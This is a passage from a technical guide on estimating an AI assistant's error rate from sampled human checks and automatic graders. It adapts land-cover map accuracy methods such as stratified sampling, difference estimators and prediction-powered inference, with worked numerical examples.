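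If the auditor had ignored the flags and checked 1,000 answers at random, the standard error would have been 0.71 points. The auditor would have had to check about 1,890 answers at random to match the stratified design's standard error of 0.52 points.

An auditor who has already drawn a simple random sample can still get most of this gain through post-stratification, which means sorting the checked answers into flagged and unflagged and applying the same weights. Tyukavina and colleagues explain that this is about as precise as a stratified sample with proportional allocation. Here the standard error would be about 0.54 points. However, the random sample contains only about 50 flagged answers, too few to measure the flag's user's accuracy well.

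### Errors that the grader missed

Most of the uncertainty in both examples comes from errors that the automatic labels missed. In the audit, the unflagged stratum contributes about 94% of the variance. Each checked answer in that stratum stands for about 1,357 answers in the log (950,000 divided by 700), compared with about 167 in the flagged stratum. The 210 errors among the flagged answers represent 35,000 wrong answers, and the 14 among the unflagged ones represent 19,000. By chance, reviewers could easily have found 10 or 18 unflagged errors instead of 14, which would have changed the estimate to 4.9% or 5.9%.

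Similarly, about 95% of the variance in the forest map's estimate of deforested area comes from the two stable strata, where interpreters found only three missed pixels. Heavy weights also magnify reviewers' mistakes. One wrong verdict on an unflagged answer moves the audit's estimate by 0.14 points, eight times as much as a wrong verdict on a flagged answer.

*Mitigating the effects of omission errors on area and area change estimates* (Olofsson, Arévalo and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem in countries that seek payments for reducing deforestation. These countries typically have far more intact forest than cleared land. A few missed clearings in the large forest stratum can widen the interval so much that a country cannot show statistically that deforestation fell, and it may lose the payment. A company trying to show that its assistant has improved could have the same problem.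 If a second audit with a similar standard error put the error rate at 4.4%, the interval for the one-point improvement would run from −0.4 to 2.4 points, so the company could not rule out that nothing had changed.

The remedy is to split the large stratum so that the missed errors are concentrated in a smaller part of it. Map makers do this with the buffer strata described earlier, and an auditor can do it with the grader's scores. Suppose 100,000 of the unflagged answers only just passed and 12% of them are wrong, while the other 850,000 have an error rate of 0.8%. The auditor still checks 300 flagged answers, but divides the other 700 checks between 200 borderline answers and 500 clear passes. The standard error falls from 0.52 to 0.43 points. Reaching 0.43 points without the split would take about 1,430 checks instead of 1,000.

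Most of the missed errors are now in a stratum where each checked answer represents 500 others. The clear passes still contribute more than 60% of the remaining variance, because each error found among them represents 1,700 answers.

The auditor gets most of this benefit only by making the split before drawing the sample. Using the scores only afterwards, to reweight the original 700 checks, would give a standard error of about 0.51 points, because only about 74 of those checks would be of borderline answers.

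This affects how to set up a grader whose flags will serve as strata. Tyukavina and colleagues say that a map used to define strata can tolerate many false detections if it misses little, while a map used to send officers to stop illegal logging should have few false detections, even if it misses more, to avoid wasted trips. By the same reasoning, a grader should flag generously if its flags define strata, and sparingly if each flag leads to a correction that users see. The benefit of splitting still depends on correctly guessing where the missed errors are. Olofsson, Arévalo and colleagues consider the methods feasible but call for more research before making further recommendations.

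### Outputs with unequal chances of selection

The cell formula works when the automatic labels are the strata and every output in a stratum has the same chance of selection. Many audits don't meet these conditions. A more general rule weights each checked output by the inverse of its inclusion probability, so an answer with a 1 in 4,000 chance of entering the sample counts as 4,000 answers. To estimate the error rate, the auditor adds up the weights of the wrong answers and divides by the size of the population or, if that is unknown, by the sum of all the weights. In the audit above, the weights are 167 and 1,357, and the rule gives the same 5.4%.

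Auditors need the rule for samples like the one described earlier, in which they draw one conversation in 2,000 and check one random answer from each. Suppose half of 1,000 sampled conversations contain two answers and the other half contain twenty, and reviewers find errors in 4% of the answers from the short conversations and 10% of those from the long ones. The raw error rate is 7%. Answers from short conversations have a weight of 4,000 and those from long ones a weight of 40,000, so the weighted error rate is about 9.5%. The standard error is about 1.2 points, roughly what a simple random sample of 570 answers would give. The design lost precision by sampling long conversations too thinly, and the analysis can't recover it.

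With these weights, the auditor can also assess a grader whose flags were not used to define the strata. For such cases, Tyukavina and colleagues recommend direct estimators, which add up weighted units without first building a confusion matrix. Suppose a new grader examines the 1,000 answers that reviewers have already checked. It flags 200 of the 210 errors in the originally flagged stratum and 7 of the 14 in the other. The raw counts give a detection rate of 92% (207 of 224 errors), but the estimate with the original weights is 79%. The auditor can also estimate the new grader's user's accuracy by dividing the weighted number of errors it flags by the weighted number of all its flags.

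### Why map makers dropped kappa

For decades many map makers reported the kappa coefficient, which is meant to measure agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the audit, the grader's labels agree with the reviewers' on 96.6% of answers. If the grader had assigned the same number of flags at random, they would have agreed on 90.1%, so kappa is 0.66.

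Olofsson and colleagues strongly discourage using kappa for maps and give three reasons. Kappa does not describe the accuracy a user would encounter, and it understates the chance that a randomly chosen pixel is correct. (The grader judges 96.6% of answers correctly, not 66%.) Its correction for chance also unreasonably treats the proportions of the map's classes as the product of random labelling. Finally, kappa correlates so strongly with overall accuracy that reporting both is redundant.

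Map makers adopted kappa partly because overall accuracy can hide complete failure on a rare class. Kappa does reveal this failure, since a grader that flagged nothing would have a kappa of zero. But its producer's accuracy for wrong answers, the share of them it flags, would also be zero, which makes clear that the grader is failing to catch wrong answers.

Some researchers who study text classifiers still find kappa useful. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) lists it among the single figures that help a developer choose between classifiers, and notes that it doesn't require treating either set of labels as the truth. Anglin also warns that such summary figures give less information about how a classifier errs. This is true of the F1 score, the harmonic mean of user's and producer's accuracy. The flag in the audit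 has an F1 of 0.67, which would be the same if the two accuracies were swapped, although a grader that misses more errors needs a different fix from one that raises more false alarms. Tyukavina and colleagues accept F1 for comparing maps, provided that both accuracies are reported with it.

### Better intervals for small samples

The intervals so far, called Wald intervals, extend 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. They work badly when there are few checks or when accuracy is close to 100%. In the forest example, the sample contained only one missed pixel of forest gain, and the producer's accuracy for forest gain is 85% ± 23 points, so the interval extends to 108%.

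Anglin tested several kinds of interval by simulation, measuring how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true value. When a classifier's true precision or recall was 95%, the Wald interval contained the true value only 66% of the time with 20 relevant texts in the sample, and 40% of the time with 10. This is mainly because a classifier that is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of making no mistakes on 20 texts, and the Wald interval then shrinks to a single point at 100%. The basic bootstrap, which resamples the checked texts many times and takes the middle 95% of the results, did just as badly because resampling a set with no errors can't produce any.

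Three alternatives performed much better. The Agresti–Coull interval, which Anglin recommends as the default, adds two successes and two failures to the data before applying the Wald formula. If reviewers find 1 error in 20 medical answers, the Wald interval for the error rate runs from −5% to 15%. The Agresti–Coull interval, calculated from 3 errors in 24, runs from 0 to about 26%. The Wilson interval, which makes a similar adjustment, runs from 1% to 24%. The Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage but is somewhat wider. In the simulations, coverage never fell below 92.5% for Agresti–Coull, while Wilson's dropped to 89% in one extreme case.

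None of these formulas applies to F1, because it is not a simple proportion. Anglin proposes adding one observation to each cell of the confusion matrix before running the bootstrap. When 10% of texts belonged to the class of interest and the sample had 30 to 100 texts, the ordinary bootstrap's coverage rarely reached 90%, while the adjusted version's coverage was almost always at 95%.

The relevant sample size for an estimate is the number of cases used to calculate it. For the producer's accuracy of a grader, that is the number of wrong answers found. Anglin calculates that estimating a value of 80% to within five points takes 245 such cases. In a log where 5.4% of answers are wrong, a simple random sample would need about 4,500 checks to find that many wrong answers.

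### Intervals for clustered and stratified samples

Anglin simulated samples of 5 to 50 people who each wrote about 30 texts, with a true accuracy of 90% and a correlation of about 0.1 between results for the same person. The ordinary Agresti–Coull interval, which ignores this clustering, contained the true accuracy only about 65% of the time.

To correct for clustering, the analyst first divides the number of claims by the design effect to get an effective sample size. The analyst then multiplies that size by (1.96/t)² to allow for the small number of clusters, where t is the larger cutoff used in place of 1.96 for small samples. For an audit of 600 claims, 30 from each of 20 answers, with a correlation of 0.1 between claims in the same answer, the design effect is 3.9 and the effective size is 154. With 20 clusters, t is 2.09, which lowers the effective size to 135. If 90% of the claims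 are correct, the Agresti–Coull interval extends about 5.2 percentage points either way, compared with 2.4 if the auditor had treated all 600 claims as independent.

In Anglin's simulations with 20 people, the first step alone gave 93.0% coverage and both steps together gave 94.7%. The simulations with clusters used only one level of accuracy and one correlation structure. Anglin gives no typical correlations for real texts, so an auditor has to estimate the correlation from the audit's own claims.

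The effective sample size of a stratified audit is e(1 − e) divided by the variance of the estimate, where e is the estimated error rate. For the million answers it is about 1,890, and a Wilson interval based on that number runs from 4.5% to 6.5%, slightly higher than the Wald interval of 4.4% to 6.4%. The adjustment is probably too small, because most of the uncertainty comes from just 14 missed errors. For the unflagged stratum alone, the Wilson interval is 1.2% to 3.3% and the Wald interval is 1.0% to 3.0%. Tyukavina and colleagues describe the choice of interval method as an open research question.

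The Wald formula would be most misleading if reviewers had found no errors among the 700 unflagged answers. The estimated error rate would then be 3.5%, with a standard error of only 0.13 points, but by the rule of three, the grader could still have missed about 4,100 wrong answers.

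## How facts are checked, and what the checkers' own errors do

The formulas above assume that the reviewers' verdicts are correct. Those verdicts come from the response design, the written protocol for turning a sampled output into a reference label. For maps, Olofsson and colleagues divide it into four parts: the unit that interpreters judge, the evidence they use, the rules for turning that evidence into a label, and the definition of agreement with the map. Auditors of text need all four, and they should write the rules before anyone reads the sampled answers. Otherwise reviewers will decide hard cases as they meet them, sometimes inconsistently.

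### Splitting answers into claims

If the unit is a claim, someone has to turn each answer into a list of claims. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually complete protocol, used to check 1,913 claims from Japanese answers by eleven language models. Another model first split every sentence into statements that each make one point. It then replaced pronouns with names, restored missing links of time and cause, added necessary context, and reworded each claim so that a reviewer could verify it. For example, "She moved there in 1998 and won the prize two years later" might become "Ana Ruiz moved to Oslo in 1998" and "Ana Ruiz won the Holm Prize in 2000".

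Automatic tools are not very consistent in how they split answers into claims. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) ran VeriScore, an automatic scorer of long answers, twice on the same responses and got identical claim lists for fewer than half of them. Two of the researchers also read 300 extracted claims and agreed that 24 weren't claims. The number of claims is the denominator of a claim-level accuracy figure, so an auditor comparing two models should split both models' answers the same way and finalize the lists before reviewers start.

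True but irrelevant claims can inflate the share of claims counted as supported. When Amatya and colleagues stopped giving credit for them, that share fell by 4 to 7 percentage points in biographies and by 11 to 15 points in answers to general instructions, for models that answered at length. Niwa and colleagues had reviewers label each claim's role, and found that 25% of the claims directly answered the question and 65% were supplementary. An auditor can report these groups separately so that correct supplementary claims don't obscure a wrong answer.

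The alternative is to judge whole sentences. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) did this in *DeepFact* for long research reports written by AI agents, partly to avoid errors in splitting sentences up. They counted a sentence as supported only if every part of it was.

### Evidence and dates

Niwa and colleagues accepted evidence only from 1,397 preselected web domains, including those of government bodies, universities, companies and newspapers. All reviewers of a claim saw the same set of up to ten pages and recorded the passage on which they based their verdict. The researchers excluded two fact-checking sites because they were building a test for automatic fact-checkers and did not want the pages to reveal the verdict. An auditor who only wants correct labels has less reason to exclude such sites.

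The choice of evidence can change measured accuracy more than the choice of model. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked biography claims against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 points. Most of the claims that lost support may still be true, because VeriScore labels a true claim with no supporting evidence the same as a false one. Reviewers therefore need separate labels for claims that the evidence refutes and claims that it doesn't settle.

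Whether an answer is correct also depends on the date. Map makers need reference images from the same period as the map, because a later image may show a clearing that did not exist when the map was made. Answers in a March log are most naturally checked against the facts on the day the user received them. An answer that named the right chief executive on 3 March was correct even if she resigned a week later. Niwa and colleagues found that the answers to 46% of their questions could change over time.

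The auditor also has to decide whether reviewers may use evidence published after that date. Niwa and colleagues did not allow it. Later evidence, such as revised statistics, can make labels more accurate, but reviewers who use it will also mark some answers wrong that matched the best information available at the time.

### Claims that don't fit "true" or "false"

A partly true claim is like a map pixel that is half forest and half field. Olofsson and colleagues list several options for such pixels, including assigning a primary and a secondary label, and recording the share of each class. Reviewers of text could similarly give a strict and a lenient verdict. If a model writes that a bridge opened in May 1932 when it opened in March of that year, the claim fails the strict test but might pass the lenient one. The auditor can report accuracy under both tests but should choose the main figure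 in advance.

Some statements can't be checked because they are neither true nor false. Niwa and colleagues put 9% of their claims in this group, including recommendations, hypotheticals and vague comparisons such as "a large budget". Negative claims needed a special rule, because few pages report that something has not happened. If a claim said that an agency had made no announcement, and none of the pages mentioned one, reviewers marked it as supported. This rule is convenient, but a poor search can lead reviewers to mark a false claim as supported.

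Refusals get their own label, as described earlier, and answers without any claims also need a scoring rule. VeriScore gives them a score of zero. Amatya and colleagues trained one model to be more factual, and its answers were often a single word. That model scored 10% with this rule and 78% without it.

Omissions are harder to measure. An answer about a drug can make only correct claims and still leave out a dangerous interaction. Automatic scorers often approximate completeness by counting supported claims up to a target, such as 20 for a biography. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the target could move a combined score by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Counting also gives every supported fact equal weight. For high-stakes topics, before reading the model's answer, reviewers could instead list the facts a safe answer must contain. The auditor could then report omissions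 as a separate rate.

### Double review and disagreement

In blind double review, two people label the same item without seeing each other's verdict, the automatic grader's verdict or the name of the model. An adjudicator settles their disagreements. Niwa and colleagues had three reviewers label every claim, at about nine minutes of work and about $7.50 per claim. A verdict backed by evidence overrode a verdict of "not enough information", so a single reviewer who misread a page could overrule two who found nothing. A majority vote settled conflicts between "supported" and "refuted", and two more people discussed the few cases that these rules left open.

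Two other people later relabelled 50 of the claims, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of them. However, they used the passages that the original reviewers had chosen, so the exercise tested whether people read a passage in the same way, not whether they would find the right one.

Reviewers agree more often about short answers than about claims from long ones. In *Consistency Is the Key* (2025), two people judging short answers to factual questions agreed on 88% to 96% of items, depending on the dataset. Two researchers who labelled 300 claims for Amatya and colleagues agreed on 78%. That sample was balanced between claims VeriScore accepted and claims it rejected, so agreement on ordinary output could differ.

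Map interpreters have similar difficulties. Foody (2024), in *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment*, cites a study in which experts agreed on 78% of ponded water and 71% of slush on ice shelves. In another study, from Amazonia, experts agreed on 92% of primary forest but only 49% of second-growth forest. Radoux, Waldner and Bogaert (2019), in *How response designs and class proportions affect the accuracy of validation data*, put the typical accuracy of interpreting aerial and satellite images at about 80%, with individual interpreters ranging from 11% to 100%. They attribute errors partly to misreading and partly to losing attention during long, monotonous work, which probably happens to fact checkers too.

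Annotators can agree on a label that is wrong. Olofsson and colleagues distinguish interpreter variability, which is disagreement between interpreters about the same unit, from interpreter bias, which is error in the label. Double review measures only variability. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two annotators labelled about 8,800 steps and claims from AI research agents, spending 10 to 20 seconds on each. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.83 before discussion and complete afterwards. The discussion removed the variability, but the final agreement is no evidence that the labels are right.

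### From true accuracy to measured accuracy

Let t be the share of outputs that are correct, s the share of correct outputs that reviewers accept, and a the share of wrong outputs that they accept. The share they accept overall is

q = s·t + a(1 − t)

Suppose 95% of answers are correct, and reviewers accept 98% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones. The measured accuracy is then 93.1% + 0.5% = 93.6%. Reviewers record the other 6.4% of answers as errors, but about 30% of these (1.9 percentage points) are correct answers they wrongly rejected.

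The same reviewers do more damage as the model improves:

| True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Recorded errors that are the reviewers' own |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80.4% | 8% |
| 90% | 89.2% | 17% |
| 95% | 93.6% | 30% |
| 99% | 97.1% | 69% |
| 99.9% | 97.9% | 96% |

As a model improves, it gives more correct answers that reviewers can wrongly reject and makes fewer real errors. Even a perfect model would score only 98% with these reviewers. If a new version cut the true error rate by 80%, from 5% to 1%, the audit would show a reduction of only 55%. The row for 80% true accuracy looks right only because the wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers nearly cancel out.

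Maps of rare land changes show the same effect. According to *Ground reference data error and the mis-estimation of the area* (2013), errors in the reference data can make the estimated area of change up to a hundred times too large when the change affects 1% of the land or less.

A larger sample makes the estimate of q more precise, but not the estimate of the true accuracy, t. With 1,000 random checks, a 95% interval around 93.6% runs from 92.1% to 95.1%, which just includes t. With 10,000 checks, the interval narrows to between 93.1% and 94.1% and excludes t. Choi and colleagues show that an auditor who knows s and a can solve the relation for t, but that checking more outputs does not remove uncertainty about those two rates.

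In a stratified audit, these mistakes matter most where real errors are rare. In the earlier audit of a million answers, reviewers found 14 errors among the 700 unflagged answers they checked. They would have recorded the same number if the grader had missed no errors and they had wrongly rejected 2% of correct answers.

Rechecking only the recorded errors biases the result in the model's favour. In the example with 95% true accuracy, a sample of 1,000 answers would contain about 64 recorded errors. A perfect second check would clear 19 of them and raise the measured accuracy to 95.5%. This is closer to the truth but slightly too high, because about five wrong answers remain among the 936 that reviewers accepted.

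*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) describes this trap. The researchers reviewed 46 cases in which the models disagreed with human labels and found that many of the human labels were wrong. Correcting them would have raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 91%, but the researchers called that conclusion premature because nobody had rechecked the cases where the model and the labels agreed. An auditor should also recheck a random sample of accepted answers. The sample needs to be large to find the remaining errors, because 100 of the accepted answers above would contain about 0.5 errors on average.

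Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. If three reviewers with these error rates worked independently and the majority decided, measured accuracy would be 95.0%, and only about 2% of the recorded errors would be reviewers' mistakes. If all three relied on the same outdated page, they would agree on the same wrong verdicts, so neither voting nor double review would catch them.

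Reviewers can also make the same mistakes as the model, for example by consulting the web page where it learned a false fact. If this raised the share of wrong answers they accept from 10% to 60%, measured accuracy would be 96.1%, higher than the true figure.

Shared mistakes also affect the measured accuracy of a map or an automatic grader. In one set of scenarios in *Assessing the accuracy of land cover change with imperfect ground reference data*, a 10% error in the reference labels lowered the apparent producer's accuracy by 18.5% when the map's errors and the reference errors were independent, but raised it by 12.3% when they were correlated. A grader and a reviewer who both read the top search results probably have correlated errors, which would make the grader look better than it is.

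### When the model knows more than the reviewers

Map makers require reference labels that are clearly more accurate than the labels under test. For model outputs, each answer can be treated as implicitly labeled "correct", and in the example 95% of those labels are right. The reviewers meet the requirement there because they judge 97.6% of the answers correctly, but they no longer meet it once the model's accuracy passes about 97.8%. Foody points out that even when the reference is more accurate than the map, its remaining errors still cause bias.

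Olofsson gives two ways to obtain better labels. The first is to use better evidence than the map maker had. For text, this could be a court record or a company's accounts that the model did not consult. The second is to use the same evidence with a more accurate process. A model with web access may have read the same pages as the reviewers, in which case the reviewers need more time, specialist knowledge or a more careful procedure. Reviewers don't need to know the answer beforehand, but they must be able to find evidence that settles it.

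Huang and colleagues had specialists with PhD-level training check AI-written reports about questions in their own fields. They hid claims with known answers among the sentences to be checked, and the specialists judged only 60.8% of these correctly. About four in five of the hidden claims were false, so the specialists must have missed at least about a quarter of the false ones. The 60.8% figure doesn't show how often specialists mislabel ordinary claims, because the hidden claims were mostly false ones that the researchers had made by altering real sentences. An auditor can estimate s and a by hiding claims in the same way, provided the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones.

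Over three rounds, the specialists read the verdicts and reasoning of progressively stronger AI fact-checkers and decided whether to change their own labels. Their accuracy on the hidden claims rose substantially, to 90.9%, though some of that gain may have come from the extra time they spent on the same claims.

The specialist and the AI were both wrong at first on 11% of the hidden claims, and no specialist corrected any of these. On another 3%, the AI led a specialist to abandon a correct verdict. Reviewers who record their own verdict before seeing the AI's can use its help and still keep a blind measurement. These rounds revisited only claims on which the expert label and the AI disagreed, so an auditor who used the method would still need to recheck some of the agreements.

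AI checkers can also replace people altogether for some material. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that AI judges with a fact-checking tool matched the reference labels for long factual answers more often than human annotators did. The paper also cites earlier evidence that an answer's assertive tone can distort how many errors people see in it. But an AI checker may share the tested model's training data and search results, so auditors would need to test whether the two make the same mistakes.

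### Reporting what nobody could verify

Some claims remain undecided after a careful search. They still belong to the population, and dropping hard cases can change what is being measured. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), people's accuracy on a set of images was 60.4% when judged against the original labels. Accuracy rose to 78.4% on the 27 images that remained after the researchers corrected the labels and dropped ambiguous cases. The researchers attribute much of the increase to the new mix of cases, which had 21 images in one class and 6 in the other.

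An auditor can instead report bounds, as for answers missing from the log, by counting every undecided item first as wrong and then as right. Niwa and colleagues labelled 929 factual claims as supported, 250 as refuted and 559 as undecided. Among the decided claims, 79% were correct, but the bounds for all 1,738 run from 53% to 86%. (Most of the models were old, and the questions came from misleading posts on social media, so none of these figures describes a current product.)

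The bounds are not a confidence interval, as Choi and colleagues stress about similar bounds for unchecked outputs. If reviewers check 1,000 random answers, find 900 correct and 40 wrong, and leave 60 undecided, the bounds are 90% and 96%. Adding a margin for sampling error at each end widens the range to about 88% to 97%. In a stratified audit, the auditor calculates both bounds with the usual weights.

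A bigger sample would narrow the sampling margins but not the six-point gap between the bounds. To narrow that, the auditor could give a random 20 of the 60 undecided answers to a specialist with more time. If the specialist settled all 20 and found 14 correct, the estimate for the whole sample would be 94.2%, with some added uncertainty because the 20 are only a sample of the 60. If some stayed undecided, there would still be bounds, but they would be closer together. The bounds account only for undecided answers, so reviewers' mistakes on the other 940 could still put the true accuracy outside them.

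## Correcting an automatic grader with human checks

Suppose an automatic grader reads all two million of March's answers and passes 90% of them. Reporting this as 90% accuracy would be pixel counting, since it treats every grader verdict as correct. The mistake would look credible because the log is so large that the usual 95% interval around the pass rate extends only 0.04 percentage points either way.

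The relation between true and measured accuracy given earlier for reviewers also holds for a grader, where s is the share of correct answers it passes and a is the share of wrong answers it passes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, point out that the direction of the bias depends on the model's true accuracy. Suppose s is 98% and a is 50%. The pass rate is then too high for any model that is less than about 96% accurate, and too low for better ones. It also understates improvement, rising only from 88.4% to 93.2% when true accuracy rises from 80% to 90%.

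### Working backwards from the grader's error rates

An auditor who knows s and a can solve the relation for the true accuracy t, given the pass rate q:

t = (q − a) / (s − a)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect screening test. In the example, the correction gives (0.90 − 0.50) / (0.98 − 0.50), or 83.3%.

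In practice the auditor has to estimate s and a by running the grader on answers that people have already checked. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected figure, which combines three sources of uncertainty:

variance = [ q(1 − q)/N + t²s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − t)²a(1 − a)/m₀ ] / (s − a)²

N is the number of graded answers, m₁ the number of correct answers used to estimate s, and m₀ the number of wrong answers used to estimate a. With two million graded answers, the first term is negligible. If the auditor uses 150 correct and 50 wrong answers, the standard error is about 3.2 points and the margin is ±6.2 points.

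If the auditor ignored the grader and reviewers judged 200 random answers by hand, the margin would be ±5.2 points, so using the grader's two million verdicts made the audit less precise. This happens because the correction divides by s − a, which is 0.48 here, and that roughly doubles every error in the estimates of s and a. If the grader passed only 10% of wrong answers, the same 200 checked answers would give a margin of ±2.6 points. The correction removes the bias of any grader that does better than chance, but it saves human work only if the grader is good. The formulas of Lee and colleagues imply that a grader that is equally reliable on correct and wrong answers must judge at least about 85% of each correctly to improve on checking by hand.

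Even the ±6.2 margin is optimistic. Only a sixth of March's answers are wrong, so reviewers would have to check about 300 random answers to find 50 wrong ones. If they checked 200, they would find about 33, and the margin would be ±7.0. An auditor who already has a stock of checked answers can choose the mix of correct and wrong ones, and Lee and colleagues propose using a pilot of about ten of each to decide it. The best mix here, about 117 correct and 83 wrong answers, still gives a margin of ±5.8.

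The formula can also give accuracies below 0 or above 100%. If a small sample put s at 96% and the grader passed 97% of the log, the corrected accuracy would be 102%. Lee and colleagues limit the interval to 0–100%. They also add one success and one failure to the counts behind s and a, much like the Agresti–Coull adjustment.

### Correcting the average gap

For the difference estimator, reviewers check a random sample of the log, and the auditor measures how far the grader's pass rate on that sample is from theirs. This method does not use s or a. Suppose the reviewers check 200 of March's answers and accept 170, or 85%. The grader passed 184 of the same answers, or 92%, so it was 7 points too generous. Subtracting 7 points from the grader's pass rate of 90% over the whole log gives 83%.

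In symbols, if f is the automatic score of an answer and y is the human score (1 for correct and 0 for wrong), the estimate is

(1/N) Σ fᵢ − (1/n) Σ (fᵢ − yᵢ)

The first sum covers all N answers in the log, and the second covers the n that reviewers checked. In a random sample, the average gap f − y is an unbiased estimate of the average gap over the whole log, so the corrected estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the grader is. Its variance is approximately the variance of the gap divided by n. The gap is zero when the grader and reviewers agree, so a grader that rarely disagrees with reviewers gives a narrow interval. If they disagree on 20 of the 200 answers (17 wrong ones that the grader passed and 3 correct ones that it failed), the margin of error is ±4.3 points.

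Forest surveyors use the same formula to estimate area. In Olofsson's version, f is the value that the map gives a pixel, y is the reference observation, and the second term is the map's estimated bias. Survey statisticians had published the estimator by 1976. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues popularized it in machine learning under another name in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which combines a few trusted labels with many model predictions. They call the second term the rectifier, and their formula for a mean is the one above. In one of their examples, a forest survey, showing that the Amazon had lost forest took 21 trusted labels with a model's predictions and 35 without them.

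Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, compares the formulas for prediction-powered inference and the difference estimator, and argues that the newer literature has not fully acknowledged where its core estimators come from. The 2023 paper does name the difference estimator, however. Prediction-powered inference mainly extends the older method to more quantities. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) notes that survey statisticians concentrated on means and totals, while the newer work also covers quantities such as regression coefficients. An accuracy audit estimates a mean, so the older theory of strata and allocation applies to it directly.

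Survey statisticians treat the log as the whole population, so the grader's average over it is a known number. Prediction-powered inference treats the log as a sample from a larger stream of answers, which adds the variance of f divided by N to the variance of the estimate. The same term accounts for the added uncertainty when the grader scores only a random sample of the log to save money. Scoring 5,000 answers instead of all two million would increase the margin of error only from about 4.3 to 4.4 points.

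### How much weight to give the grader

The difference estimator can also be written as a correction to the human result. Reviewers accepted 85% of the sample, but the grader passed 92% of the sample and only 90% of the log. The sample therefore seems to be slightly easier than the log, and the estimator lowers the 85% by the full two points. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, multiply this adjustment by a weight λ:

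estimate = human accuracy in the sample + λ × (pass rate in the log − pass rate in the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the difference estimator, and a weight of 0 gives an estimate based only on the human scores. When N is large, the weight that minimises the variance is the covariance of the human and automatic scores divided by the variance of the automatic scores. Survey statisticians call this version the generalised regression estimator.

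For a grader that only passes or fails answers, the best weight, λ, is the share of correct answers among those it passed minus the share among those it failed. In the sample, 167 of the 184 passed answers were correct (90.8%), as were 3 of the 16 failed ones (18.8%), so λ is 0.72. The estimate is 85% minus 0.72 times two points, or 83.6%.

The stratified estimator from the earlier sections gives the same figure. Passed answers make up 90% of the log and failed answers 10%, and 0.90 × 90.8% + 0.10 × 18.8% is also 83.6%. The two rules are algebraically identical for a pass-or-fail grader. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that with random checks and a large sample, no standard estimator has a smaller variance than this one. For two labels, their optimal estimator is the post-stratified one that Card brought to map making.

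They also prove that, with random checks, the difference estimator always has a smaller large-sample variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the grader is perfect. The correction uses the checks only to learn about the grader. It ignores the most direct evidence they contain, which is that reviewers accepted 85% of a random sample. For a true accuracy of 83.3%, 200 random checks give these margins on average:

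| Method | Margin (points) | Random hand checks that would give the same margin |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±7.0 | 110 |
| Human verdicts alone | ±5.2 | 200 |
| Difference estimator | ±4.3 | 291 |
| Tuned difference estimator | ±4.1 | 310 |

Tuning the weight improves precision only slightly in this example, but it matters more as the assistant becomes more accurate. The plain difference estimator is more precise than human verdicts alone only if the best weight is above one half. If the assistant were 97% accurate and the grader had the same error rates, more than half of the answers the grader marked wrong would be correct, and the best weight would be 0.42. With 200 checks, the margin would then be ±2.6 points for the plain difference estimator, ±2.4 for human verdicts alone, and ±2.1 for the tuned version.

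Many graders give a score, such as 1 to 5, instead of a verdict. Using a single weight assumes that each extra point raises the chance of a correct answer by the same amount. Chen and colleagues replace each score with the average human result at that score, which gives a more precise estimate when the relationship between score and accuracy is not a straight line. Olofsson reports a related pattern in mapping, where the stratified estimator is typically more efficient for yes-or-no categories such as deforestation, and the regression estimator for continuous quantities such as the percentage of a plot that has lost its trees.

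### When there are few checks

According to the original PPI++ paper, the method's intervals always improve on those from human labels alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this holds only for large samples. The auditor has to estimate the weight from the same few checks, and errors in the weight add variance. For normally distributed data, tuning helps only if the correlation between human and automatic scores exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for n = 20 checks and 0.07 for n = 200. The grader in the example has a correlation of about 0.60 with the reviewers, so by this rule of thumb tuning would help even with 20 checks.

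The reported interval is a bigger concern because the usual method uses the weight that minimizes the estimated variance, then computes the interval as if that weight had been fixed in advance. This interval is always narrower than the one from human labels alone, even when the true error is larger. In a test on protein data with 20 labels, Mani and colleagues found that the tuned intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, even though the predictions correlated well with the labels (0.81).

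Their remedy is cross-fitting. The auditor splits the checks into two halves, estimates the weight on each half, applies it to the other half and averages the two results. This removes the small bias that tuning introduces, and in the same test the intervals did about as well as those from human labels alone. If the grader is useless, however, the variance is 1 + 2/(n − 2) times what it would be without the grader, where n is the number of checks. That is an increase of 11% for 20 checks and 1% for 200.

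In *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, Martinon, Merad and Raki (2026) present a software library that recommends bootstrap intervals when there are fewer than 50 human labels, or fewer than 50 per stratum in a stratified audit. The bootstrap still fails when the reviewers and the grader never disagree in the sample, just as it does when a sample contains no errors. If reviewers agree with the grader on all 40 answers they check, the correction appears to have no uncertainty, although by the rule of three the true disagreement rate could be as high as 7.5%.

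### Strata for the difference estimator

In a stratified audit, the auditor estimates the average gap within each stratum and weights it by the stratum's share of the log. Ordinary strata should separate accurate answers from inaccurate ones, but *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* shows that strata for the difference estimator should group answers on which the grader makes similar errors. A stratum in which the grader scores every answer 10 points too high needs few checks, even if the answers vary widely in accuracy. The best allocation of checks follows Neyman's rule, with the standard deviation of the gap in place of the standard deviation of correctness.

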